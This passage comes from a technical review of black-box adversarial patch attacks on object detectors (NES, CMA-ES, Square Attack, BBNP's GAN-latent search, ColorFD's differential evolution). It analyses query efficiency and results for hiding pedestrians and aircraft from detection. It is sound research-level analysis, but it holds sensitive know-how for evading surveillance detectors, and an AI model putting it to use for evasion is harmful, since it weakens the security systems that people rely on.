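Pairing greatly reduces the random error in the update. Suppose the current score is 0.80 and the noise changes it by about 0.01 in either direction. Without pairs, the noise samples get weights of 0.79 or 0.81, so the useful difference is small compared with the 0.80 that multiplies every random vector. Subtracting the two scores in a pair cancels the 0.80. Subtracting the average score of all the candidates would achieve most of the same reduction without doubling the calls. Lapid and colleagues use an NES-type update, and their pseudocode shows neither correction,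 although an implementation could easily include one.

### One update in numbers

Take a toy patch with three grey values, all at 0.50, and a detection score of 0.80 as the objective. Suppose that raising the first value by 0.1 raises the score by 0.04, raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.02, and the third has no effect. The true gradient is then (0.4, −0.2, 0), which the attacker doesn't know. With σ = 0.1 and two noise samples, the attacker makes four calls:

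| Noise sample | Score with the noise added | Score with the noise subtracted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 1.5, −1.0) | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

For example, the first candidate patch is (0.60, 0.45, 0.58). Multiplying each noise sample by its difference and adding the results gives (0.09, −0.08, 0.10). Dividing by 2Mσ, which is 0.4, gives an estimate of (0.225, −0.20, 0.25).

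The estimate has the correct sign for the first two values, but its largest entry is for the third, which has no effect on the score. In both samples, the third entry happened to have the same sign as the difference in score, and there were no other samples to average this out.

Ilyas and colleagues then use only the signs of the estimate and change every pixel by the same small amount. With a step of 0.02, the toy patch becomes (0.48, 0.52, 0.48) and its score falls to 0.788. They also clip the result so that no pixel differs too much from the original image. A patch has no such limit, but its colours must be valid. The search then draws new noise around the new patch. For a universal patch tested on 40 images, this one update would take 160 image calls.

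Ilyas and colleagues tested the method by trying to make a classifier assign each of 1,000 images to a randomly chosen wrong class, changing no pixel by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They succeeded on 99.2 percent of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

### Why the number of variables matters

The useless third entry in the toy example becomes a serious problem when there are 196,608 entries. A linear objective, F(x) = g·x plus a constant, shows how serious. The pairs remove the constant, and the estimate becomes

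$$\hat g=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(g\cdot\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

Let g have length 1. The part of the estimate that lies along g then averages 1, which is correct. But each noise sample also has d − 1 components at right angles to g, which are irrelevant to the objective, and averaging shrinks them only slowly. For a single sample the expected squared length of the estimate is d + 2. For M samples it is

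$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2=\frac{(d+2)+(M-1)}{M}=\frac{M+d+1}{M}.$$

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the useful part divided by the whole length, so it is typically about

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{M}{M+d+1}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate points exactly along the gradient, and 0 means that it is at right angles to it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) derives almost the same squared length, (M + d − 1)/M, for noise samples of fixed length. With M = 110, the number of candidates that Lapid and colleagues test per round, the formula gives:

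| What the search varies | Number of variables | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a 256 by 256 colour patch | 196,608 | 0.024 |
| Pixels of a 60 by 60 colour patch | 10,800 | 0.10 |
| Pixels of a 20 by 20 colour patch | 1,200 | 0.29 |
| Latent vector used by Lapid and colleagues | 128 | 0.68 |
| Any 120 variables | 120 | 0.69 |

If the 110 candidates were 55 pairs, the cosine would be 0.017 for the largest patch and 0.55 for the latent vector, the short list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image.

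On a linear objective, a step along a gradient estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.024 improves the objective only 2.4 percent as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Adding samples raises the cosine slowly, and reaching 0.5 for the largest patch would take about 65,500 noise samples per update.

The formula assumes that the objective is linear over the range of the noise, the scores are exact, the noise samples are independent and Gaussian, the constant has been removed, and no pixel reaches the limit of its colour range. A detector's objective is nonlinear and discontinuous, and scores for a universal patch depend on which images the attacker used. I expect most departures from these assumptions to make the estimate worse.

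 Extra noise in the scores certainly does.

The formula may be too pessimistic. The general analysis in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* implies that the largest safe step for the 196,608-value patch would be about 1,800 times smaller than with true gradients. Yet the same paper reports tuning language models with up to 66 billion parameters using a single noise sample per step. It explains that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, so the number of variables matters much less. That argument relies on starting from a well-trained model, and a patch search has no comparable starting point. The classifier attack by Ilyas and colleagues is a closer comparison. It succeeded with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, presumably because small changes to that many pixels add up even when the direction is poor.

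Reducing the number of variables helps only if the remaining ones still affect the objective. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove this for attacks on classifiers that return only a label. Their expected cosine is close to

$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/n},$$

where B is the number of queries, n the number of dimensions in which the noise varies, ρ the share of the gradient's length that lies within those dimensions, and c a constant between 0.64 and 1. For 100 queries over all 150,528 values of an image, they get about 0.02. Choosing a sixteenth of the dimensions at random gains nothing, because ρ falls to about 0.25 and cancels the benefit of the smaller n. With a well-chosen sixteenth they reach ρ = 0.5, which doubles the cosine. (They put the result at around 0.06, but their own formula allows at most 0.05.) The 0.68 for the latent vector has a similar catch: it measures how well the search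 can find its way among the images that the generative model produces, and those may not include the best patches.

### Adapting the noise

With a fixed σ, NES treats all directions alike. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), which *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes as the state of the art among evolution strategies, learns which directions deserve more noise. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the sampling rule as

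$$x_k\sim m+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C),$$

where m is the current centre of the search and the matrix C sets the shape of the noise. The algorithm ranks the candidates, takes a weighted average of the best ones as the new centre, and adjusts σ and C. If a score depends on the contrast between two neighbouring colours and hardly at all on their shared brightness, C can come to favour noise that suits this difference. On a simple quadratic objective, C approximates the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which evens out steep and shallow directions.

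The drawback is the size of C, which has 8,256 separate entries for 128 variables and 19.3 billion for 196,608. Wierstra and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal when there are many variables, but this discards the correlations between them. *A CMA-ES-Based Adversarial Attack Against Black-Box Object Detectors* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) instead reduces the number of variables and changes only pixels inside the object's box. The attack hid a chosen object in 86 percent of cases with an average of 5,124 queries, and all objects in 74 percent of cases with an average of 6,154.

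### Random search with squares

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient and only has to determine which of two candidates is better. It makes a random change to the current image or patch, calls the model, and keeps the change only if the objective falls. It discards a bad change after one call, whereas NES includes the irrelevant part of every noise sample in its update.

A search without gradients still has to propose changes that have a fair chance of making a difference. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes one randomly placed square at a time, shifting each colour channel by a uniform amount across the square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 50 pixels a side to 3 for an image 224 pixels wide and a budget of 10,000 queries. The search starts from a pattern of vertical stripes, to which convolutional networks proved especially sensitive.

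Squares suit these networks because their filters process small square windows, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. This is consistent with results on the classifier ResNet-50, where changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average, compared with 93 for rectangles of uniform colour and 73 for squares of uniform colour. All of these versions kept a change only if it helped, so the shape and colouring of the changes account for most of the gain. On the same classifier, Bandits, a method based on gradient estimates, averaged 727 queries, and two methods based on CMA-ES averaged 270 and 417.

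Random search also works better than following gradients where local gradients are misleading. On one digit classifier with misleading gradients, a white-box attack restarted 100 times reduced accuracy to 36.0 percent, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 percent. A detector's objective also has flat areas, but changing a square of the patch can cross one only if the square is large enough to do so in a single step.

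Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, adapted the idea to real patches, again on classifiers. Their Patch-RS begins with randomly placed squares in extreme colours. Each step either moves the patch a short distance or repaints a square inside it, and both kinds of change get smaller over time. On 500 images, with a patch of 20 by 20 pixels (0.8 percent of the image) and up to 10,000 queries, the results were:

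| Attack | Success on VGG | Mean queries on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 55.1% | 5,879 | 40.6% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | 79.5% |
| True gradients | 98.3% | not given | 82.2% |

A patch of this size has only 1,200 pixel values, for which the linear formula gives a fairly good cosine of 0.29 with 110 samples. Random search still won clearly, so the number of variables can't fully explain its advantage.

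Patch-RS also did better on universal patches, which are meant to make a model assign any image to a chosen class. With 50 by 50 patches, it succeeded in 70.8 percent of cases, compared with 45.8 percent for the better of two attacks that estimate gradients. Croce and colleagues compute the objective on 30 images at a time and allow 100,000 queries. If each query tests one candidate patch on all 30 images, a full run takes 3 million model calls on single images.

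Random search has a weakness when used to find universal patches. If each candidate were tested on different images or random views, a mediocre one could beat the current patch because its images were easy, and the search would keep it. Croce and colleagues hold the images and patch positions fixed for 10,000 queries before drawing new ones, so the candidates tested in between are compared fairly.

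### Search methods compared on detectors

Liang and colleagues' Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) adds three things to Square Attack. A region prior limits the search to parts of the image that probably contain objects. In the main experiments, these parts come from the detector's own boxes. A sign flip pushes the pixels in the two halves of each square in opposite directions, which the researchers hope will split the region between different boxes and prevent a replacement box from appearing. Parallel steps change up to four squares in a single call, and this number falls to one as the search goes on.

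The table gives the mAP after attacks by PRFA and four existing methods on the first 100 images of the COCO validation set. Each method had about 4,000 queries per image and could change each pixel by at most 0.05. ATSS and FCOS are one-stage detectors. ZO-SignSGD and SignHunter are attack methods that both use the signs of an estimated gradient.

| Search method | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
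|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| NES | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| SignHunter | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| PRFA | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

NES barely affected any of the detectors, which is unsurprising given the number of dimensions. A 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 values. Even if all 4,000 calls went into one gradient estimate, its cosine similarity with the true gradient would be only about 0.07 for a linear objective. The budget was also well below the median number of calls that Ilyas and colleagues needed to attack a classifier, although their task was harder because they had to produce a chosen wrong class.

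The largest improvement is from NES to Square Attack. PRFA clearly outperforms Square Attack on Faster R-CNN and does so by a small margin on ATSS and YOLOv3, but it does slightly worse on FCOS. Navaratnarajah and colleagues later found that Square Attack also outperformed PRFA on YOLOv11.

Liang and colleagues also tested the three additions separately on Faster R-CNN, with a clean mAP of 0.52 in this experiment:

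| Version | mAP | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Squares only | 0.28 | 3,787 |
| With region prior | 0.26 | 3,667 |
| With region prior and sign flip | 0.24 | 3,342 |
| With region prior and parallel steps | 0.22 | 3,513 |
| With all three | 0.21 | 3,331 |

The parallel steps lower the mAP most, and the flip mainly saves queries. Liang and colleagues credit the flip with 29 percent of the fall in mAP and 97 percent of the saving in queries, but they measure the mAP share from the version with squares only and the query share from the version with the region prior. Adding the flip last saves 182 queries and lowers the mAP by 0.01, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 images.

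All these detector results come from attacks that change the image faintly, so they do not measure patch attacks. The benchmark is still useful for choosing a search method because it tested all five methods on the same images and detectors, under the same limits. Random search did better than NES, which matches what Croce and colleagues found with patches on classifiers. The region prior has no direct use once a patch's position is fixed. Repainting several squares in one call would be easier to adapt to patches, but a 20 by 20 patch leaves little room for squares that don't overlap.

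## Why search a generative model instead of pixels?

NES did badly on pixels partly because most of each noise sample doesn't affect the objective. Square Attack deals with this by changing whole squares at a time. Lapid and colleagues kept the evolution strategy, but their Black-Box Naturalistic Patch (BBNP) uses it to search the inputs of an image generator, about 128 numbers, which the generator turns into a patch. They also wanted patches that look like ordinary pictures, since a guard may notice a shirt covered in garish noise, but this aim conflicts with making the search more efficient.

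### From a latent vector to a patch

The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. BBNP uses only the generator from BigGAN, a GAN trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The generator takes a latent vector and a class such as "dog" and returns a picture of that class. During training, each entry of the latent vector is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, so a new vector drawn the same way usually gives a plausible dog. A small change to the vector changes many pixels together and tends to keep the picture coherent. The attack never changes the generator's weights.

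The idea of searching BigGAN for patches comes from *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021). That attack has full access to the detector and back-propagates the detection loss through the patch and the generator to the latent vector. BBNP instead estimates the gradient from returned detections. The attacker runs the generator locally, so generating a patch uses no detector queries.

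One round of BBNP goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 110 noise vectors, multiplies each by σ and adds it to the current latent vector z.
2. BigGAN turns the 110 resulting vectors into 110 patches.
3. The program pastes each patch onto the people in a set of images, at a size that depends on the person's box. It also rotates and resizes the patch at random and changes its brightness, so that the search favours patches that tolerate such changes.
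4. The detector processes the images, and the program computes one loss for each patch.
5. The program averages the noise vectors, weighted by these losses, to estimate the gradient, and moves z the other way.
6. Any entry of z that has gone beyond a fixed limit returns to that limit.

The search runs for 1,000 rounds, which gives the budget of 110,000 candidates.

### The loss and the update

The loss has three terms:

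$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{det}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{tv}}+\lambda_{\text{cls}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{cls}} .$$

The first is the sum of "person" scores described earlier, and the only one that depends on the detector. The second, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{v^2+h^2},$$

where v is a pixel's difference from the one below it and h its difference from the one to its right. With v = 0.3 and h = 0.4, a pixel adds 0.5. A uniform area adds nothing. The third term comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier also trained on ImageNet, and falls as the patch becomes easier to recognise as a member of a chosen class. Lapid and colleagues added it because the patches otherwise came out very abstract, even though BigGAN already receives a class as input.

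The update is

$$z_t=\operatorname{clip}\big(z_{t-1}-\alpha\,\hat g,\;-\tau,\;\tau\big),$$

where ĝ is the estimated gradient of the total loss, α the step size and τ the limit on each entry, set to 20. The program takes the step with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each variable's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This helps with noisy estimates, since errors that point in different directions from round to round partly cancel.

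The attacker can differentiate the generator and the classifier exactly, since only the detector is a black box. BBNP still estimates the gradient of all three terms from the same 110 noise samples, so random variation in the smoothness and class terms adds to the error in ĝ. Computing those two gradients directly and using the samples only for the detection term would avoid this added error without extra queries.

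### Results on Tiny-YOLOv3

Lapid and colleagues tested BBNP on INRIA, a collection of photographs of pedestrians, and chose images with one person to make the search easier. That choice avoids the trouble that a sum of scores has with several targets. Their detector here was Tiny-YOLOv3, a small and fast member of the YOLO family. Four of their results form a two-by-two comparison, with AP in percent and lower values meaning a stronger attack:

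| Search method | Varies pixels | Varies the latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 79.6 | 68.2 |
| Evolution strategy | 77.7 | 23.2 (BBNP) |

Replacing random search with an evolution strategy on pixels lowers AP by only 1.9 points. Moving random search from pixels to latent vectors lowers it by 11.4 points. BBNP, which makes both changes, lowers AP to 23.2, whereas adding the two separate reductions would predict about 66. So neither the smaller search space nor the evolution strategy alone accounts for the result.

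The linear formula for gradient estimates predicts a far better direction over 128 numbers than over all the pixels of a large patch, which is a plausible reason to search a generative model. Random search doesn't estimate a direction, so it gains less from the smaller space.

However, the table makes pixel search look weaker than it is. The same experiments include two more elaborate random searches on pixels, and both did far better than the plain one. Square Attack reached an AP of 43.9 and Sparse-RS reached 41.6. Repainting squares, without any generator, therefore closes 38 of the 56 points between plain random search on pixels and BBNP. BBNP is still ahead of Sparse-RS by about 18 points, a large margin. But the latent space should be compared with a good pixel search, and its advantage is then about a third of what the two-by-two table suggests.

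### How much does covering the person contribute?

Any opaque patch on a person's chest hides part of the person. Hu and colleagues measured this effect on INRIA by testing unoptimised patches. They used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth, so AP without a patch is 100 by construction. On Tiny-YOLOv3, a random pattern lowered AP to 78.9, a grey patch to 67.5 and a white one to 66.5.

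These figures are very close to three of the four in the two-by-two table. Both pixel searches (79.6 and 77.7) ended near the starting figure for a random pattern, and random search on latent vectors (68.2) did no better than a grey sheet. It seems likely that these three searches did little more than cover part of the person, and that only BBNP found a pattern that interferes with the detector.

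The two experiments use different patch sizes. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) gives its patch size as 20 percent of the person's box, while BBNP's is 25 percent. A larger plain patch should lower AP further, which would make the weak searches look even weaker. If a plain patch at BBNP's size gave an AP of 66.5, covering the person would account for about 33 of the 77 points that BBNP takes off a clean AP of 100. The share is probably higher because BBNP's patch is larger. Results also vary by chance. In the supplement, three patches that were trained with true gradients and differed only in their initial latent vector had a mean AP of 15.0 on Tiny-YOLOv4, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Estimated gradients are unlikely to give steadier results. A difference of 1.9 points between two pixel searches is therefore not meaningful,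 but a difference of 45 points between two latent searches almost certainly is.

Patch size has a strong effect. When Hu and colleagues enlarged a GAN patch on Tiny-YOLOv4, AP fell from 74.6 at a scale of 0.10 to 36.8 at 0.15, 17.3 at 0.20 and 5.9 at 0.25. A query-based attack that uses a slightly larger patch than its rivals can therefore appear to have a much better search. Every patch paper should report results for a grey sheet of the same size on the same images, since this is the easiest way to separate the effect of size from that of the search.

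### What gradients still buy

Lapid and colleagues also list two white-box patches, with APs of 8.4 and 16.9. BBNP's patch is weaker than both at 23.2, which is respectable compared with 16.9 but far from 8.4. The gap could come from the search, which relies on noisy estimates, or from the generator, which may be unable to produce the strongest patches.

Hu and colleagues' results help separate these explanations because they used true gradients, which make the search much less of an obstacle. The table compares their GAN patches, each made for the detector in its row, with the pixel patch Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2. All figures are AP in percent on INRIA.

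| Detector | Grey patch | GAN patch | Pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 64.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

The pixel patch is stronger on every detector, including the five it was not made for, so restricting the search to BigGAN's pictures weakens a gradient-based attack. Without gradients, the restriction helps, because a query-based search can make progress over 128 numbers but mostly fails over 196,608. On Tiny-YOLOv3, the restriction weakens the gradient-based attack only slightly (10.0 against 8.7), while BBNP's result in much the same space is 13 points worse than the gradient-based one. This suggests that BBNP's weaker result is mainly due to its search method. The comparison is rough because the patch sizes and the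 limits on the latent vector differ, but BBNP's larger patch should have helped it.

### The choice of generator

The choice of generator also limits which patches the search can find. Hu and colleagues mostly used the class "dog", but they also tried birds. A bulbul patch made for YOLOv2 lowered that detector's AP to 23.4, compared with 12.1 for the dog. A penguin was nearly as good as the dog on Tiny-YOLOv3 (12.6 against 10.0), and a peacock was much worse on Tiny-YOLOv4 (25.2 against 8.7). They also replaced BigGAN, whose latent vector has 120 entries, with a StyleGAN2 that was trained on anime faces and has a 512-entry latent vector. Its three patches lowered the AP of Tiny-YOLOv4 only to 34.3, 36.1 and 40.2.

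All these attacks used gradients, so the differences between them reflect the images each generator can produce more than the difficulty of the search. More latent dimensions did not help when the generator could produce only anime faces. A query-based attacker would have to rerun the search for each class or generator to discover this, testing 110,000 candidates per run.

The restriction may matter more once a patch has to tolerate changes of view. Hu and colleagues trained a patch under a combination of rotation, shifting, creases, occlusion and blur, then tested it under the same changes. It lowered the detector's AP to 60.4, only slightly better than the 63.4 for a patch trained without them. They suspect that BigGAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that withstands all the changes at once. Training with only in-plane rotation lowered AP under rotation from 13.4 to 10.2,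 though this could be chance, given how much results varied between starting points. BBNP uses a milder set of changes (rotation, brightness and size), but it has the same limit and less information for working around it.

### Do the patches look natural?

The clipping limit is supposed to keep the patches realistic. Hu and colleagues explain that BigGAN was trained on vectors drawn from a normal distribution, so vectors near the origin should produce its most realistic pictures. BBNP's limit of 20 is very loose by that standard. In about 99 percent of random 128-number vectors, every entry lies between −4 and 4. BBNP can push entries five times as far, well outside the range used in BigGAN's training, and Hu and colleagues set an even looser limit of 50. BBNP's loose limit may well explain why Lapid and colleagues got abstract patches and had to add a classifier.

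Tightening the limit would make the patches more natural but weaker. Hu and colleagues made five patches whose latent vectors had different largest entries and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The less natural patches lowered AP more. They argue that detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore ordinary variation, such as a picture of a dog on a shirt, so a patch that resembles ordinary pictures is less likely to fool them. For BBNP, this means that the part of the latent space with the most convincing pictures also contains the fewest effective patches.

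Lapid and colleagues surveyed 40 people about how the patches look. For a yes-or-no question about one patch, 40 answers give a standard error of at most 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a convincing picture from an obvious fake. However, the survey covered only a small number of patches. Adding participants would make the ratings of those patches more precise, but we still wouldn't know whether another run of the search would produce an equally natural patch. A better survey would include patches from many runs, with different starting vectors and classes, including the failures.

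Hu and colleagues ran two surveys with 24 people each. The first mixed three GAN patches with twelve earlier adversarial patches. Two of the GAN patches were voted natural by 66.7 and 75 percent of participants, compared with 8.3 percent for a patch by Thys and colleagues and 50 percent for one from another pixel-based method. The second survey mixed six GAN patches with six real images. All participants voted a real dog photograph natural, and 62.5 percent voted for a GAN patch. The GAN patches therefore look more natural than the pixel patches, although many participants still did not find them natural. BBNP's patches may look somewhat more or less natural than these, since it has a tighter limit and a classifier but a much noisier search.

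### Two tests of BBNP's settings

The comparison mentioned earlier, between objectness alone and objectness times class probability, was also made with this method. Lapid and colleagues plot the total loss during the search for different versions of the objective, on both Tiny-YOLOv3 and Tiny-YOLOv4. These curves are a poor basis for choosing between the two objectives. A class probability is at most 1, so for the same patch and detections the product can never exceed the objectness. If a detection has an objectness of 0.80 and a "person" probability of 0.75, the first loss is 0.80 and the second is 0.60, although the detector's output is identical. A lower curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better attack. A fair test would compare the detector's AP on images containing the finished patches.

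The other test varied the number of candidates per round. Lapid and colleagues expected more candidates to work better, because they give more accurate gradient estimates, but found the lowest loss with 70. They suggest that the extra error from using fewer candidates makes the search explore more widely. This is possible, and the loss in accuracy is modest: for 128 variables, the linear formula gives a cosine of 0.59 with 70 candidates and 0.68 with 110. Chance could also explain it, since results vary a lot with the starting vector. Several runs at each size would be needed to find out whether 70 is really as good. If it is, the same 1,000 rounds would take 70,000 candidates instead of 110,000.

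### Inconsistencies in the paper

Lapid and colleagues describe two set-ups. In one place the latent vector has 128 entries and the patch is 256 by 256 pixels. In another they give 120 entries and 128 by 128 pixels. Both combinations exist. TensorFlow's BigGAN-deep-256 takes 128 numbers and returns 256 by 256 images, and the pretrained models in PyPI's *pytorch pretrained biggan* use the same vector length. The other pair matches the BigGAN that Hu and colleagues used. Lapid and colleagues also call their generator "BigGAN2", apparently after a sentence in Hu and colleagues' paper where the 2 is a footnote number. Their description seems to include some details of the earlier set-up, but the paper's text doesn't establish which generator produced the results.

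With either generator, searching the latent space is far easier than searching pixels. A patch of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values, about 410 times as many as a latent vector with 120 values. The larger set-up gives a ratio of 1,536, which the paper rounds to a thousand. Which generator was used therefore matters little for the main argument, but anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know, because the two produce different images.

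Two formulas also can't be right as printed. The last line of the pseudocode sets the new latent vector to the weighted noise alone, but the update equation elsewhere in the paper subtracts that noise from the old vector. The smoothness term is a plain sum over pixels. If each pixel in a 256 by 256 patch differs by 0.02 from the one below it and the one to its right, the term is about 1,850, or 185 after multiplication by 0.1. The detection loss for an image with one person is usually below 1, so the search would smooth the patch regardless of the detector's output. The program presumably averages over pixels instead, since an attack that lowers AP to 23.2 must be using that output.

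### Diffusion models as the next search space

Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in small steps, now produce better images than BigGAN, and several groups have used them to make natural-looking patches. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four diffusion-based attacks on YOLO detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. One uses the detector's loss to adjust the latent, averaging over views so that the patch still works when printed. Another modifies the latent's frequencies at the last diffusion step. A third keeps a user-chosen style, and the fourth alters the whole image instead of adding a patch. Like the work of Hu and colleagues, these attacks use the detector's loss to steer the generator directly. The survey does not present any of them as a search using returned boxes and scores, and no query-based search of a diffusion model for detector patches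 seems to have appeared.

BBNP's method doesn't carry over easily to diffusion models. Lapid and colleagues chose a GAN because its latent vector is small and it generates images quickly. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, start from a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 16,384 numbers in all. With 110 samples per round, the linear formula gives a cosine of 0.08, closer to that of a pixel search than to BBNP's 0.68. Each candidate would also take many passes through a large network on the attacker's own computer, and BBNP tests 110,000 candidates.

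Searching without gradients would save the attacker the large amount of memory and time needed to back-propagate through the whole series of corrections. To benefit from this, the attacker would have to vary only a few directions in the latent and hold the rest fixed, or vary a short description of the picture instead. It is an open question whether such a small set still contains strong patches, and the results with anime faces are a reason for caution.

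## Can a patch be reduced to a few parameters?

BBNP gets its small search space from an image generator with 120 or 128 inputs. An attacker can also describe the patch directly, using a few colours, positions or points on its outline. ColorFD, the attack on aircraft detection by Guo and colleagues, places four plain coloured squares on each aircraft. Each square needs two numbers for its position and, in the usual colour format, three for its colour, which makes 20 numbers per aircraft. Guo and colleagues keep the size of the squares fixed at 0.15 of the aircraft's box, presumably meaning the side length, in which case the four squares cover at most 9 percent of the box.

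### Differential evolution

ColorFD uses differential evolution (DE), which keeps a whole population of candidates. Each member of the population is a complete set of squares for every aircraft in the image. Once per generation, the algorithm tries to replace each member x_i in three steps:

1. Mutation combines other members into a mutant v, using the formula below.
2. Crossover mixes the mutant with x_i. Each number comes from the mutant with a fixed probability and otherwise from x_i, but at least one always comes from the mutant.
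3. Selection sends the image with the new candidate through the detector. The candidate replaces x_i if its objective is lower.

$$v = x_{r1}+\beta\,(x_{\text{best}}-x_i)+\beta\,(x_{r2}-x_{r3})$$

Here x_best is the best member of the population, the other three are random members, and β sets the step size. The table follows a single square through one attempt with β = 0.5. To keep the table short, the colour is a single red value.

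| | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member to replace, x_i | 20 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Best member | 40 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Random member r1 | 30 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Random member r2 | 60 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Random member r3 | 50 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Mutant | 45 | 40 | 0.30 |
| New candidate after crossover | 45 | 30 | 0.30 |

The mutant's horizontal position is 30 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) + 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 45. The vertical position happens to keep its old value of 30 in the crossover step.

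The differences between members determine how far the search moves. At the start the members are scattered at random, so the mutants are too. Once most members have a square on the same part of the wing, their positions differ by only a few pixels, and the mutants stay close by. NES with a fixed noise level doesn't adjust this way. But a small population can settle on a mediocre patch, and the differences are then too small for the search to escape it.

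A patch with few parameters can still take many queries to optimize. Guo and colleagues run ColorFD's search for 100 generations and give the population size only as a multiplier of 3. In SciPy, a library commonly used for this kind of search, the population size is the multiplier times the number of variables. If ColorFD does the same, an image with four aircraft, which has 80 variables, needs a population of 240 and about 24,000 queries.

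### Keeping the progress on each aircraft

That estimate leaves out the hybrids that ColorFD tests when a new candidate fails to lower the total. In the earlier example, the old candidate gave two aircraft the values 0.90 and 0.40, and the new one gave them 0.50 and 0.85. The hybrid uses the new squares on the first aircraft and the old squares on the second. If squares on one aircraft don't affect the other's value, the values are 0.50 and 0.40, and the total falls from 1.30 to 0.90. The algorithm keeps the hybrid and starts from it when it moves to the next aircraft.

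This works because aircraft some distance apart can be treated as nearly separate problems of 20 variables each. The extra image call for each hybrid checks that the aircraft don't affect each other. Copying all the improved aircraft at once would need only one extra call, and should usually work just as well when they are far apart. The algorithm also accepts hybrids that tie with the old candidate, so the search can keep moving through areas where the objective is flat.

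### Probing for sensitive regions

ColorFD can first look for the parts of an aircraft where a coloured square most affects the detector's score. It slides a window across the aircraft's true box, tries each colour from a preset list at every position, and records how much the score changes. It picks the connected area with the strongest response, leaves the best colour there, and repeats the process on the altered image until it has found enough regions. DE then searches for positions only within these regions.

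Guo and colleagues call this a finite-difference method, but it measures the effect of a whole square instead of estimating a derivative for each pixel. The square's effect is large enough to show up in the returned score. Leaving each chosen colour in place matters because a second square on the same spot may add little. But because the method adds one square at a time, it can miss two places that affect the score only in combination.

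Guo and colleagues report that probing each aircraft takes a substantial number of queries. As an illustration, 100 window positions, eight colours and four regions would require 3,200 queries for a single aircraft before DE has tested anything.

### Results on YOLOv5u

The test set has 100 images with 407 aircraft from DIOR, a collection of aerial and satellite images. The aircraft are roughly 30 to 300 pixels across, so on the smallest, each square is only four or five pixels wide. The comparison includes one other black-box attack (Bbox-Att) and two gradient-based attacks (BADEI and AP-PA). AP-PA comes from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022).

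| Method | ASR on YOLOv5u | AP on YOLOv5u | ASR on YOLOv3u |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1.47% | 98.2% | 4.67% |
| Noise patches | 2.95% | 96.9% | 7.13% |
| Bbox-Att | 42.51% | 54.8% | 43.49% |
| AP-PA (gradients) | 58.97% | 31.7% | 69.53% |
| BADEI (gradients) | 77.64% | 21.8% | 77.15% |
| ColorFD, unguided | 70.76% | 21.5% | 71.50% |
| ColorFD, with probing | 79.61% | 14.5% | 78.87% |

On YOLOv5u, noise patches hide 12 of the 407 aircraft, six more than the detector misses without a patch. ColorFD hides 288 without guidance and 324 with it. Covering part of the aircraft therefore explains very little of the result, unlike in the tests of large patches on pedestrians. Plain squares with random colours and positions would be a closer control, since a detector may respond to fine noise on a small square much as it does to grey. The starting population consists of such squares, so its average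 ASR would provide this control without extra queries.

*Black-box adversarial patch attacks using differential evolution against aerial imagery object detectors* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Bbox-Att. According to Guo and colleagues, this attack also uses DE, but it reduces the number of texture variables before searching for a patch texture. It seems to do this using small sub-patches, because the comparison sets the patch dimension to 40 and the sub-patch size to 10. If these sizes are in pixels, the full patch would have 4,800 colour values.

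Even unguided, ColorFD beats Bbox-Att by 28 percentage points on YOLOv5u. Running ColorFD with ordinary selection, which compares only the totals, would show how much of this gap comes from treating each aircraft separately.

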